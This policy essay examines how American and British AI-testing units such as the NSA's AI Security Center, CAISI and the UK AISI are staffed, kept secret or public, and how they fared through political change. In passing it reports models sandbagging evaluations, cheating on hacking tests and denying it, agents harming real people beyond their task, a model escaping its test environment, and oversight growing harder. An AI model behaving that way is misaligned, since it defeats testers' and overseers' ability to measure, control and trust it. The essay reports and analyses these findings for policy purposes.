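An agency's total headcount is an unreliable basis for estimating how many of its staff can test a frontier model. In 2023, Ian Hogarth counted one frontier AI researcher among roughly 1,500 civil servants at Britain's science department. The same proportion of the NSA's 39,000 people would be 26. At NIST, 82 of 2,547 full-time equivalents work on AI, which would scale to about 1,250 people at the NSA. The second estimate is nearly 50 times the first, and neither the science department nor NIST resembles the NSA.

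Many of the 82 staff at NIST work on measurement science and standards rather than testing, and CAISI's base funding is only about a fifth of the AI program's budget.

Testing a frontier model takes an unusual mixture of skills. The tester has to build a realistic task, connect the model to the right tools and run many attempts. Interpreting a failure is often harder. If a model fails to break into a simulated network, it may be too weak, the network may have a fault, or the tester may have given poor instructions. The model may also have recognized the test and deliberately underperformed. A skilled linguist or satellite engineer at the NSA would have little basis for telling these explanations apart.

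The NSA's hackers are much closer to having the right skills. Unlike many AI researchers, they know what a realistic intrusion looks like, and they could probably learn to test models faster than a new institute could hire. But they already have jobs that the agency considers urgent. A developer who offers an unreleased model for 30 days needs testers who are free that month, and we can't tell how many are free from the size of the workforce.

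An agency's overall size matters for rarer problems, such as the encryption findings of 2026, when the NSA already had the mathematicians it needed. The NSA's overall size is therefore a better guide to how it would cope with an emergency than to how many models it can test in an ordinary year.

The NSA's budget is no more helpful. If it is about $15 billion, even the high estimate for the AISC is less than 1% of it, so the center could double in size or close without visibly changing the published totals.

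### Measures that agencies could publish

Counting results would avoid some of these problems, because the public mainly needs to know whether a unit can do its job. Civilian bodies have started to publish such counts. The UK AISI counts more than 30 models, a total DSIT repeats in its annual report, and CAISI counts more than 40 evaluations. These totals are not directly comparable, because a tester can evaluate the same model several times.

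In its fiscal 2027 submission, NIST proposed a clearer measure, the number of published reports on tests of frontier models. It expected to publish eight in 2027 with the extra money and four without it. CAISI's reports have been paused since June 2026, so the center could now publish none while testing as many models as before. The measure also favors many shallow reports over a few thorough ones.

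Developers also publish some evidence. Transformer noted that OpenAI's report on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's report on Mythos and Fable credited the UK AISI with finding several weaknesses and CAISI with none. These credits are a useful sign of who finds problems, though the companies choose what to mention and CAISI may report its findings privately.

A national security unit could publish a short yearly notice with six measures:

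- How many models it tested before their release.
- The median number of days it had each model.
- The share of tests it finished before the developer's planned release date.
- How many weaknesses it reported to developers, and the share they fixed within 90 days.
- How many staff are qualified to run tests, in a band such as "25 to 100."
- How often later events showed that a test had missed a serious ability.

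Suppose the NSA reported that in one year it tested nine unreleased models, with a median of 21 days per model, and finished six of the tests in time. Suppose it also said that it reported 70 weaknesses, of which developers fixed 50 within 90 days, that it had between 25 and 100 qualified staff, and that it had missed one ability that customers later discovered. Readers would learn that the unit is working but often finishes late, and Congress could ask whether it needs more people or more time with each model. The NSA could publish all this without revealing which models it tested, how the tests work or what score makes a model "covered."

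The measure of missed abilities is the most valuable of the six, and agencies would like it least. The other five can look good even when a unit runs many poor tests. It is also the hardest to define, because an ability found later may come from improvements the developer made after the test. Even a rough version would give the unit a reason to check its old results.

### Whether the measures would help adversaries

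Security officials have a serious objection to all of this, because facts that are harmless alone can be revealing together. A foreign service could compare the notices from year to year. If the number of tests fell from nine to two, it could infer that the NSA was short of staff or that developers had stopped cooperating, and it might choose that moment to act. Small numbers are especially revealing. If four American companies make models of this kind and the NSA reported working with three, a spy could probably identify the fourth and treat it as an easier target.

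There is some precedent for publishing figures despite the risk. Before 2007, no law required the U.S. government to publish a total for the national intelligence program. It now publishes one every year, and the Department of War says that releasing the military total does not endanger classified activities. Britain's NCSC, which is part of an intelligence agency, reports each year how many serious cyber incidents it has handled. But a total covering many agencies reveals far less than a figure for one center, so the American precedent supports publishing something but doesn't establish how much.

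Most of the danger comes from timing and detail, and agencies can control both. They could publish the notice six months after the year ends, give small numbers as ranges and leave out how many developers took part. They should probably also withhold the number of unfixed weaknesses until developers have had time to repair them. The contents of the tests, the threshold and the names of the models should stay secret, because an attacker could use them directly.

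A capable foreign intelligence service has spies, intercepted messages and people who study the NSA full time, so it has probably already narrowed the range of 12 to 200 staff. Publishing a band of 25 to 100 would therefore give it little new information, but would reduce the range for voters and most researchers from 17-fold to fourfold.

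## What secrecy makes possible and what it prevents

The public would learn more about a secret unit's size from a yearly notice, but secrecy also affects whom the unit can hire, which computers it can use, what its tests can contain and who can act on the results.

### Effects on hiring, computing and results

A Top Secret clearance can take six months or more, while leading developers release new models every few weeks. A newly hired researcher may therefore miss several new models before they can run a classified test. The citizenship rule also excludes many of the world's AI researchers.

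Low pay may be a smaller obstacle to recruiting than it looks. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that the UK AISI has brought leading researchers into government despite offering lower salaries than private companies. Its staff can publish, which is probably part of the attraction. A secret unit paying the same salaries would find recruiting harder, because a researcher who publishes nothing for three years has little to show the next employer. But the unit can offer problems and information that no company has, as the NSA has done to recruit mathematicians for decades.

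Testers can't type a secret into an ordinary chatbot, because the question would go to the developer's servers, where people without clearances could read it. A test that contains classified information needs a copy of the model on a network approved for that level of secrecy. The network must have enough specialized chips, and the developer must hand over the model file, which is very valuable, and supply each new version. If the model behaves oddly, the engineers who know it best may lack the clearance to examine it there. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) reports that by August 2025 Anthropic had spent more than a year working with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which looks after American nuclear weapons, on how to run its Claude models safely in top secret environments.

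In August 2026 the UK AISI reported that AI agents with internet access had taken sustained action against real people during a hacking test, well beyond their task. Agents on a properly sealed network could not have reached those people. The institute paused its riskiest hacking tests, tightened its controls on internet access, began monitoring tests as they ran and reconsidered their design. It explained the changes in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) so that other testers could learn from them. A secret unit working on a sealed network would be less likely to have such an accident, but it would also find it harder to warn others afterwards.

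Secrecy makes test results hard to share, even with the developer. Suppose testers ask a model 50 secret questions about making a nerve agent, and it answers 30 correctly. If they tell the developer which 30 answers were correct, they confirm 30 secrets. If they give only the total, the developer knows there is a problem but not what to fix.

### The nuclear safeguards work

The strongest case for secrecy is that some tests need knowledge that cannot be public. The answer key to a test about nuclear weapons, for example, would be a partial manual for building one. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 is also stricter than ordinary classification rules because it covers information about designing nuclear weapons no matter who produces it, although lawyers dispute how far the government could enforce this against private people. So a company that tried to test its own model thoroughly could end up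 holding nuclear secrets.

Anthropic and the NNSA found a way to use secret knowledge without handing it over. They began working together in April 2024 and went through four steps:

1. NNSA staff spent a year red-teaming Claude models in a secure environment.
2. The NNSA wrote a list of signs that separate questions about building weapons from questions about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. It wrote the list at a classification level that allowed Anthropic's staff to read it.
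3. Anthropic used the list to build a classifier, a program that sorts conversations into dangerous and harmless ones, much as an email filter picks out spam.
4. Anthropic wrote test prompts based on the NNSA's examples, ran them through the classifier and sent the results to the NNSA, which checked the labels. Anthropic then improved the classifier and repeated the process.

The test used more than 300 artificial prompts, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. Because the prompts were artificial, Anthropic did not have to show the government its users' conversations, and the NNSA did not have to reveal classified material.

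The classifier caught 94.8% of the dangerous prompts, raised no false alarms, and labeled 96.2% of all prompts correctly. These figures imply that nearly three-quarters of the prompts were dangerous. If there were 300 prompts, the classifier missed about 11 of roughly 220 dangerous ones and passed all 80 or so harmless ones.

Eighty harmless prompts are too few to show that false alarms are rare. A classifier that wrongly flagged 2% of harmless conversations would still have about a one-in-five chance of flagging none of the 80. In real use, harmless conversations vastly outnumber dangerous ones. Among 100,000 harmless conversations about nuclear topics and 10 dangerous ones, the same classifier would produce 2,000 false alarms and at most 10 correct ones.

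Anthropic then ran the classifier on a share of real Claude conversations, where it raised some false alarms. When news from the Middle East prompted people to ask about nuclear weapons, the classifier flagged some conversations that were only about the news. A second system, which reviews flagged conversations together, correctly labeled them harmless. The classifier also caught dangerous prompts from Anthropic's own red-teamers, who didn't know it was running. Anthropic called this performance good but gave no accuracy figure for real use.

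The company announced the classifier in August 2025 and said it would share its approach with the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, so that other developers could build their own with the NNSA. It also hoped that others would copy the partnership for other national security risks. The public work on chemistry has been more open. In October 2026 the data company Scale AI, in partnership with CAISI, published DualChem, a benchmark meant to help government agencies judge the risks of AI in chemistry (FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026)).

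A dispute can also disrupt a private arrangement with one company. In early 2026, according to Gizmodo, the administration labeled Anthropic a supply chain risk because the company would not let the Pentagon use its technology for "any lawful purpose." It is unclear whether the dispute affected the nuclear work.

### Why a hidden benchmark is harder to game and harder to correct

Secrecy can also protect a test whose contents are not dangerous. It keeps the answers out of models' training data and makes deliberate cheating harder. Under Executive Order 14409, a developer might prefer a low score, since a high one brings a government review. If the tasks were public, the developer could train its model to fail them while leaving the model's hacking skills intact.

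The Associated Press compared AI testing with car safety, where government researchers run crash tests and share the data with the public (ABC News). Carmakers can safely know the test in advance, because a car designed to protect a dummy in a known crash will usually protect a person in a similar one. But memorizing the answers to a hacking test doesn't change how dangerous an AI model is.

The same secrecy makes mistakes harder to find. Suppose a classified benchmark has 40 tasks, and a model that solves at least 20 counts as covered and needs review. Ten of the tasks are impossible to solve because someone set up the simulated networks wrongly. A model that can solve 60% of working tasks would solve 24 if all 40 worked, but with only 30 working, it solves 18. The NSA would wrongly conclude that the model needs no review.

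Outsiders often catch errors in public tests, as they did in DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge. The NSA has capable mathematicians and hackers who can check each other's work, but they share an employer and a set of assumptions.

In *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026), Mingyan Liu objected that the NSA's director both sets the standard for AI models and decides which models meet it, so no outside expert can catch errors. Liu thought the public should not have to accept such decisions on "institutional faith rather than verifiable evidence." The federation's *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) describes a similar weakness in the private sector, arguing that safety claims about AI rest entirely on tests that companies run themselves or buy from firms they choose. A secret government test is at least independent of the developer,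 but neither kind of test lets the public see why a model passed.

### The halt to CAISI's reports

On 9 June 2026, a week after President Trump signed the order, The Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports while agencies carried out the order. According to Gizmodo's account of the story, Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, was one of the officials who gave the instruction. The instruction came amid concern that people could misuse Mythos and other advanced models for cyberattacks or to develop biological weapons. CAISI kept testing models and working with other agencies, so the pause mainly affected people outside the government.

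The center's best-known reports were about Chinese models. In September 2025 it compared three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek with leading American ones on 19 benchmarks and found them significantly weaker and less cost-effective, according to Longterm Wiki's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. CAISI later reported that Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, was highly censored in Chinese but relatively uncensored in English, Spanish and Arabic. On 1 May 2026 it published an evaluation of a newer DeepSeek model, V4 Pro. Because these findings were public, companies could use them when choosing a model, which they could not do with a classified report.

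Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, objected to the pause in a 26 June letter to Cairncross and the president's science adviser (Senator Budd's office, 2026). He praised the NSA's expertise and supported the effort to secure critical systems, but argued that open findings help other researchers and that the DeepSeek reports had helped businesses avoid unsafe Chinese products. He asked the administration to let CAISI work alongside the other agencies and publish "to the extent possible." His letter is good evidence that objections to the pause did not come only from the president's opponents.

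There were exceptions to the pause. In NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), released on 17 July, CAISI judged that the Chinese model was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release. Six days later, CAISI and the UK AISI published a joint report on Kimi K3, another Chinese open-weight model. Keeping such findings secret would protect little, because anyone can download an open-weight model and test it. Publishing a Chinese product's weaknesses also does not harm American companies.

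NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) shows how much testers can say without giving attackers much help. The testers had Kimi K3 attack a simulated company network, a 32-step task that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts and reached step 17 on average, while the strongest American models averaged 28.5 steps. The testers explained that the network had no defenders, no penalty for setting off alarms and a deliberate way in. They also warned that their estimate of the model's overall hacking ability was less certain than their estimates for other models, because it came from a single benchmark. Carnegie Mellon University has published that benchmark, so outsiders can rerun it and dispute the result.

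On 13 August Ro Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, also cited the report's finding that Kimi K3's safeguards had not stopped it from attempting cyberattacks. He cited outside researchers too, who said that the model had escaped from a test environment onto the open internet. The July report did not mention this. The researchers could find it because they could test the model themselves.

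Khanna asked the Commerce Secretary to say by 1 September why officials had blocked CAISI's reports and whether the center would keep testing Chinese models for propaganda and censorship. In its AI plan, the administration had told CAISI to study these subjects and publish its evaluations as appropriate, but CAISI's latest reports reportedly no longer covered them. Secrecy is hard to justify here, since a finding that a model avoids certain political topics in Chinese would not help hackers.

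### Secret tests and secret rules

The arguments for keeping a test secret apply less strongly to the rules around it. Knowing how long a review lasts, who takes part or how to appeal would not help a developer cheat on a hacking test. But the White House has also kept the August framework from the public.

The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued under the Freedom of Information Act for documents about the federal AI evaluation framework (Hale 2026, *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*). The government soon released 132 pages, almost all of them blacked out (Marcus 2026, *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*). In September the two sides agreed on releasing documents, but around the end of October the national cyber director's office declined to hand over key ones (The Information, *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information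 on AI Testing Framework*).

Deana El-Mallawany, the nonprofit's lead lawyer, told Marcus that secret terms and criteria were "fertile ground for corruption and autocratic abuse." The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian research group, also warned of abuse and cronyism. It asked whether a developer that made a false safety claim could still be liable for the damage after the government had approved its model. Neither offered evidence that officials had abused the process. But secrecy would also hide abuse, and a company that lost a launch date because of a rule it had never seen would struggle to prove that officials had treated it unfairly.

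### How the UK AISI keeps publishing

The UK AISI tests many of the same companies' models and has kept publishing. In July 2026 it reported that five frontier models had all cheated on hacking tests and that most would not admit it when asked (Constantin 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*). On 2 December, in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), it drew on its tests of unreleased models to warn that people are losing some of the means of overseeing AI agents. For example, models increasingly solve hard problems without writing out their reasoning.

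Attackers could make little direct use of these findings, but they matter to any company that relies on one AI model to monitor another. Classifying them would leave such companies trusting monitors that catch less than they expect. The institute handles specific weaknesses differently, because developers need time to fix them before anyone describes them in public. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in models before their release.

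The institute can publish such findings only if it has access to the models, which it has no legal power to demand. In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give the UK AISI their newest models until American agencies had tested them, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (2026). The request came from the national cyber director's office and covered Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. A senior official said this had been the policy for every new frontier model, because "they're American companies." The official did not mention the institute's publications. Even so, the institute may now see these models later than the American agencies, which publish less about them.

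### Middle paths

Governments have several options between publishing everything and publishing nothing.

A government can publish its methods and keep its results secret. For example, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) asks for comments on CAISI's draft guidance. If the draft recommended comparing ten experts who used a model with ten novices who did not, readers could point out that the comparison wouldn't separate the model's effect from the experts' skill. But if the results were secret, readers couldn't tell whether officials later followed the method or what the officials found.

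NIST is also working on hidden tests. In July it announced a platform that grades models on exclusive data in selected areas (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*). Developers can't train on questions they have never seen, and NIST could publish the scores without revealing the questions. Readers would still have to trust that the questions were good, though less so if NIST published old questions once it had replaced them.

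Combined results protect individual companies well when they cover many models. According to techUK, the UK AISI's first trends report, published in December 2025, combined the results of two years of tests on more than 30 models. A summary of the NSA's work might cover only three or four developers, and people in the industry could probably guess which result belonged to which company. Combined results are also harder to check than separate ones.

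Delayed release is probably the most underused option. Software researchers commonly give a company about 90 days to fix a flaw before describing it publicly. American classification rules already let an official set an early release date, so the NSA could classify a test result in March and release it the following March. By then the finding would be too old to help anyone choose a model, but researchers could still compare the NSA's judgment with how the model later behaved. The test tasks and any unfixed flaws would have to stay secret longer.

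Outside reviewers with security clearances could examine the secret material itself. Liu proposed using federally funded research centers, such as MITRE's security center and MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which are private organizations that work mainly for the government. They already have secure buildings and technical staff, and their contracts restrict outside work, so they would not depend on AI developers for money. They would assess the standards, and federal agencies would make the final decision, much as the government now approves cloud services. Liu accepted that the extra step would take time but thought the delay manageable.

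These centers would be independent of the developers, but much less independent of the agencies they were checking, because the Defense Department pays for much of their work. University researchers with clearances and no defense contracts would be better placed to criticize the NSA, though there are fewer of them. In either case, some of the results would need to be public. A reviewer could run a random sample of the benchmark's tasks, check whether each can be solved, and publish how many were faulty. Congress could then judge whether the benchmark worked, and nothing about the tasks would be revealed.

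## How civilian and national security units fared under the 2025 change of US government

When Donald Trump succeeded Joe Biden as US president on 20 January 2025, the NSA's AI Security Center (AISC) was nearly 16 months old and the US AI Safety Institute, now CAISI, was about 14 months old. These were the two main American AI units. Both were created under Biden, and Trump had campaigned on repealing Biden's main order on AI. What has happened to them since is a natural test of political insulation, meaning how well a body's money, leaders, mandate and findings survive a change of government or political mood.

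Six things are worth comparing:

- Survival: whether the unit still exists and does recognizably the same work.
- Money: whether its funding held up.
- Leaders: whether they left by choice or politicians removed them.
- Mandate: whether the new government changed the unit's purpose.
- Staff: whether it kept the people who do the work.
- Freedom to report: whether it could still publish the kinds of things it published before.

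The NSA does not announce who joins or leaves the AISC, so most of the public record concerns the agency as a whole. The effects of the change of government are easier to judge in the first 15 months than after April 2026, when officials were reacting to Anthropic's Mythos model as well as carrying out the new president's policies.

### CAISI's first year under Trump

Trump repealed Biden's 2023 executive order on AI on his first day in office. According to Klare's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (2026), a further order that month told senior officials to end all of Biden's measures to regulate advanced AI. The US AI Safety Institute survived both orders. It was part of the Commerce Department, which could keep it open without Biden's order. Its lack of authority probably also helped, since its agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic were voluntary and it had no regulations to end.

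The US AI Safety Institute was in a weak position. Elizabeth Kelly, its first director, left in February 2025, and the institute had no part in that month's AI summit in Paris. Its parent body, NIST, faced layoffs in cuts led by Elon Musk's Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE). The planned layoffs targeted recent hires, who made up most of the institute's staff because it was little more than a year old. By late May the institute had narrowly escaped major cuts, according to Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025).

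NIST as a whole lost many experienced people. A former official told Cybersecurity Dive that the departures were "massive" and that the remaining staff had already been overworked. The departures affected NIST's cybersecurity research, including cryptography, which the government badly needed in late 2026.

On 3 June, five days after Axios' headline, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the institute had become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, dropping the "safety" that was still in the headline's version of the name. MeriTalk reported that Lutnick complained that officials had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation, and promised that innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards."

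Lutnick changed less than this suggests. In slides for staff, NIST (2025) said that the center would stay inside NIST and be industry's main contact in the government for testing. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation credited bipartisan support for the survival of the institute's core work (MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*). The news outlet Axios also found that both parties had considered the institute important.

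The center's purpose changed. Its tests of whether AI models can help with hacking or with biological and chemical weapons would have suited either president. But NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* also assigns it to assess the state of international AI competition, resist "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments, and help ensure American dominance of international standards. These duties are in tension with testing, because a center that argues abroad against rules for American products has a reason to want those products to look safe.

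CAISI also gained some useful work. It agreed, for example, to help the General Services Administration, which handles purchasing for federal agencies, evaluate AI before the government buys it. By the spring of 2026, CAISI had a new name, a broader and more political mandate, and much the same testing work as before.

### Three directors in four months

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, as CAISI's director, then replaced him within days.

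Accounts differ on why Burns lost the job. Officials told Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, that the department had decided to go in another direction while Burns was still completing the hiring process. According to MeriTalk, The Washington Post reported that he had to resign because the White House realized he had worked for Anthropic. The Post's version is more convincing. The Pentagon had declared Anthropic a supply chain risk, and the people who chose Burns knew about his career, so the White House most likely overruled the Commerce Department.

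The NSA was already using Mythos, Anthropic's most sensitive product, at the time, according to an Axios report that Mitchell cited. Yet a past job at Anthropic apparently disqualified someone from running a small civilian center.

Chris Fall replaced Burns. He had run the Energy Department's science office in Trump's first term and then spent nearly four years at the research nonprofit MITRE. He resigned in July after three months. A Commerce official said the appointment had always been temporary, according to Axios' *Trump AI security agency head resigns* (2026). But when the department announced Fall in April, its spokesman called him the "next Director" and did not mention a short term.

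Arvind Raman, who had become NIST's director on 30 June, took over as acting head of CAISI. The department expected to announce a permanent director within weeks. It had not done so by 8 November, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

### A new reporting line to the White House

In about the month that Burns arrived and left, Lutnick invited Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, to manage CAISI jointly with him. The Information reported this, and Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) summarized its report on 12 October. By then the administration was planning to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official blamed coordination problems with the Commerce Department.

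Four weeks later, two former government officials told the Associated Press that CAISI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared that the White House would alter or mute the center's findings to please AI companies. Others told the AP that being closer to the president could bring the center more prominence and perhaps more money. Both could happen, since the White House would be more tempted to control the center if it mattered more to the president.

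The informality makes interference hard to detect. For example, if CAISI found that a popular American model would help a novice make a toxic chemical, a White House aide could ask CAISI's staff to describe the result as inconclusive. CAISI would still formally report to NIST, but NIST's director might never hear of the request.

CAISI's new supervisors had no more job security than its directors. Cairncross, one of the officials who had told the center to pause its public reports in June, lost his job within six weeks of the news that CAISI officials would report to him. DiMolfetta (2026), in *White House fires cyber director in wake of outages, sources say*, reported on 20 November that the Pentagon's chief information officer would replace him.

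### The NSA over the same months

Trump repealed Biden's order on civilian AI within hours of taking office, but he left Biden's main instructions to the AISC in force for more than 16 months. Those instructions, in NSM-25, told the AISC to develop rapid classified tests of AI models. On 5 June 2026, Trump replaced NSM-25 with the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), in which he complained that earlier administrations had slowed the use of AI with "undue bureaucracy."

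The NSA's leaders were not protected from dismissal. On 3 April 2025 Trump fired General Timothy Haugh, who had led the agency and US Cyber Command for about a year. Defense One's *Trump fires head of NSA and Cyber Command* (2025) reported that Laura Loomer, a far-right activist, had met the president and recommended dismissals. It described the firing as apparently part of an effort to remove officials who seemed insufficiently loyal. The NSA's top lawyer, April Falcon Doss, also lost her job after Loomer called for her removal. Representative Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat who helps oversee the agency in Congress, said that leading it was "not a political job" (Defense One, 2025).

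Lieutenant General William Hartman then ran both organizations as acting head for 11 months. The White House planned to nominate him for the permanent job but changed its mind. Matishak reported that by December 2025 the acting deputy director was also about to retire, and the director of operations had learned she would not get another post. The Senate confirmed Joshua Rudd as permanent head in March 2026.

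The NSA also lost about 2,000 people in 2025, according to Nextgov/FCW's *NSA has met 2,000-person workforce reduction goal, people familiar say*. That was about 5% of its 2024 workforce, which Maryland put at 39,000. Some took offers to resign early on full pay, some left for other reasons, and the agency dismissed others. One of Matishak's sources said that managers focused on senior staff near the end of their careers to keep newer recruits. This is a sensible way to protect the agency's future, but it loses the people with the most experience of past crises. Another source mentioned a rumor that about 100 senior executives were leaving.

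In November 2025, while the cuts continued and a government shutdown kept some employees at home, Nextgov/FCW's *A leadership vacuum and staff cuts threaten NSA morale, operational strength* (2025) reported that the NSA could still handle immediate tasks but was planning less for the long term. It also reported that the agency had stopped recruiting young lawyers. Most of the article's sources were anonymous and some had already left the agency, but they agreed that morale was low.

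The NSA had earlier lost a leader of its AI work. Vinh Nguyen had joined the agency's student program at 17 and become its first chief responsible AI officer, leading its adoption of AI for intelligence and cybersecurity (Council on Foreign Relations' *Vinh Nguyen*). On 19 August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, then director of national intelligence, revoked the security clearances of 37 current and former officials, including Nguyen, and accused the group of offenses such as politicizing or leaking intelligence. Hartman asked her to spare Nguyen and failed, according to WMAL (2025). Barnes and Haberman reported in The New York Times that Nguyen was one of at least three serving senior officials with reputations for nonpartisan work who lost their jobs along with their clearances.

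Nguyen was easier to remove because everyone who works at the NSA needs a clearance. An official outside the agency could end his career there by revoking his, even against his boss's wishes. CAISI researchers who do only unclassified work can't be removed this way, though a small civilian center is vulnerable in many other ways.

The AISC's public work continued through all this, and it published its guidance on protecting AI data seven weeks after Haugh's dismissal. In January 2026, in written answers to senators published in the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Additional Prehearing Questions for Lieutenant General Joshua M. Rudd* (2026), Rudd described a center that combines the NSA's knowledge of AI, cybersecurity and foreign intelligence to protect AI in military and classified systems and in the defense industry. This closely matches what General Nakasone had announced under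 Biden. Rudd was a nominee repeating what he had learned from others, so his answer doesn't prove that he valued the center, but it is good evidence that its job and its place in the agency had not changed.

The AISC's name changed in autumn 2026, as CAISI's did. The public would probably not know if the NSA had halved the AISC's staff in the meantime.

### An intelligence chief takes charge of AI policy

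On 4 October 2026, Trump chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead the Super Intelligence Force, a new task force on AI. Days earlier, Trump had hosted AI executives to sign a voluntary accord, and at the event the vice president praised working with the companies instead of regulating them, according to *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026).

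Trump assigned the task force to coordinate the federal effort to keep the United States ahead in AI. It is also meant to consult consumers, religious organizations, infrastructure providers and AI companies. It reports to the president and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. The other members named in Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) are the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the federal personnel office, none of whom comes from the Commerce Department.

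Clayton's appointment moved AI policy further toward the intelligence agencies. That spring, Cairncross had proposed putting a testing center under the director of national intelligence. Six months later the director was coordinating AI policy as a whole. But Trump did not announce any new power for Clayton over CAISI. The director already had some authority over the NSA, which he shares with the Pentagon.

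Politics had also affected Clayton's own office, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI). Gabbard was running it in August 2025. By June 2026 Bill Pulte was in charge and had fired six people and sent 45 others back to the agencies that had lent them, according to CBS News' *ODNI under Pulte fires 6 staff, sends 45 back to home agencies* (2026). A source told CBS that they had no tasks or only outdated ones. Clayton was the office's third leader in little more than a year.

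### Scoring the two sides

In the table, "strong" means a unit came through the change of government roughly intact. "Partial" means it suffered real damage but could still do its job, and "weak" means it lost most of its protection.

| Measure | CAISI | AISC and the NSA |
|---|---|---|
| Survival | Strong: open throughout | Strong: open throughout |
| Money | Partial: small budget, but the administration has asked for more | Unknown for the AISC |
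| Leaders | Weak: one director gone within days, another within three months | Weak: director fired, then 11 months without a permanent one |
| Mandate | Partial: same tests, new political duties | Strong: same job, later extended |
| Staff | Partial: escaped mass layoffs, some departures | Partial: about 2,000 gone from the NSA, including a senior AI official |
| Freedom to report | Strong until June 2026, then weak | Strong for guidance, but it never published test results |

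The NSA did better than CAISI on mandate and freedom to report, but no better on leaders or staff. Its reporting advantage is smaller than it looks, because its unit published only general advice, which politicians would have little reason to suppress. CAISI's reports judged particular companies' models, and CAISI was still publishing them 15 months after Trump took office. If the comparison had ended in March 2026, CAISI would have matched the NSA on reporting, and the NSA's leadership would have looked more troubled than CAISI's.

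Losing a director also did less harm at the NSA than at CAISI. After Trump fired Haugh, tens of thousands of people kept working under legal powers and budgets that did not depend on who was director. CAISI has perhaps a few dozen staff and relies on companies' voluntary cooperation, so its director's standing with those companies matters a great deal. A developer that had reached an understanding with Burns would have had to start again with Fall, and then with Raman.

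### Protected by status or by mission

The security agencies might have done better because governments treat national security bodies differently, or because their work happened to suit this president. If the first explanation is right, the AISC is safe under almost any president, but if the second is right, a president who wanted the NSA to stay out of private companies' affairs could quickly weaken the AISC.

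National security status brought some benefits. The hiring freeze that Trump imposed on his first day allowed exemptions for national security jobs, according to GAO's *Agency Workforce Changes*, so the NSA could in principle replace departing staff when NIST could not. The AISC was also less visible than a civilian institute because it published no findings on particular models. Few voters had heard of NSM-25, so Trump had little to gain politically from repealing it quickly, and he left it in force for more than 16 months.

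But status did not protect Haugh, Doss or Nguyen, and the security agencies received the same early resignation offers as everyone else. Status protected CISA, the agency that helps defend federal networks, even less. Trump fired CISA's first director in 2020 after the agency vouched for that year's election. In early 2026 the agency replaced its acting director. People familiar with the process told CBS News that the White House had renominated his intended successor by mistake, which the White House denied. DiMolfetta found that doubts about the nominee were still growing in November. CISA is an imperfect comparison because it is not an intelligence agency and much of its work is public. But it is a security agency whose past work had angered the president, and its leadership problems were among the worst of any of these agencies.

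CAISI, a civilian unit, had no special status, and it began the period with a name and purpose that the new government disliked. It survived by becoming more useful to that government, especially through its reports on Chinese models. This supports the mission explanation, although support in Congress also helped.

The units' missions therefore probably better explain what happened to their work. Trump's officials distrusted many people in the intelligence agencies but wanted what those agencies produced. They wanted to protect American AI from China and get it into military use. The AISC was already working on that protection and advising on how to adopt AI safely for military use, so nobody had to rewrite its mandate.

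A good fit can also reduce a unit's independence. CAISI lost most of its independence after Mythos made its work important, when the White House began to care who ran it, what it published and whom it reported to. The AISC gained importance in the same months, and Rudd's reorganization of the NSA could expose it to similar pressure from inside the agency.

This evidence comes from a single change of government. A better test would be a president who distrusted the NSA's work as much as Trump distrusted some of its people, but there hasn't been one since the AISC opened.

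### Britain's easier test

Britain changed government in July 2024, eight months after making its AI institute permanent. The new Labour ministers kept the institute and its chair, Ian Hogarth, whom the Conservatives had appointed, and later gave it four years of funding. On the intelligence side, Anne Keast-Butler remained director of GCHQ, and Labour launched the Laboratory for AI Security Research within five months of taking office. The new government did not stop either side's reports.

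The British transition was easier than the American one because British officials and agency heads normally stay in their posts when ministers change, so a new government does not expect to choose its own. It also helped that the parties agreed about the institute. Labour's promise of binding rules for the companies developing the most powerful models went further than the Conservatives' policy and made a testing body more useful.

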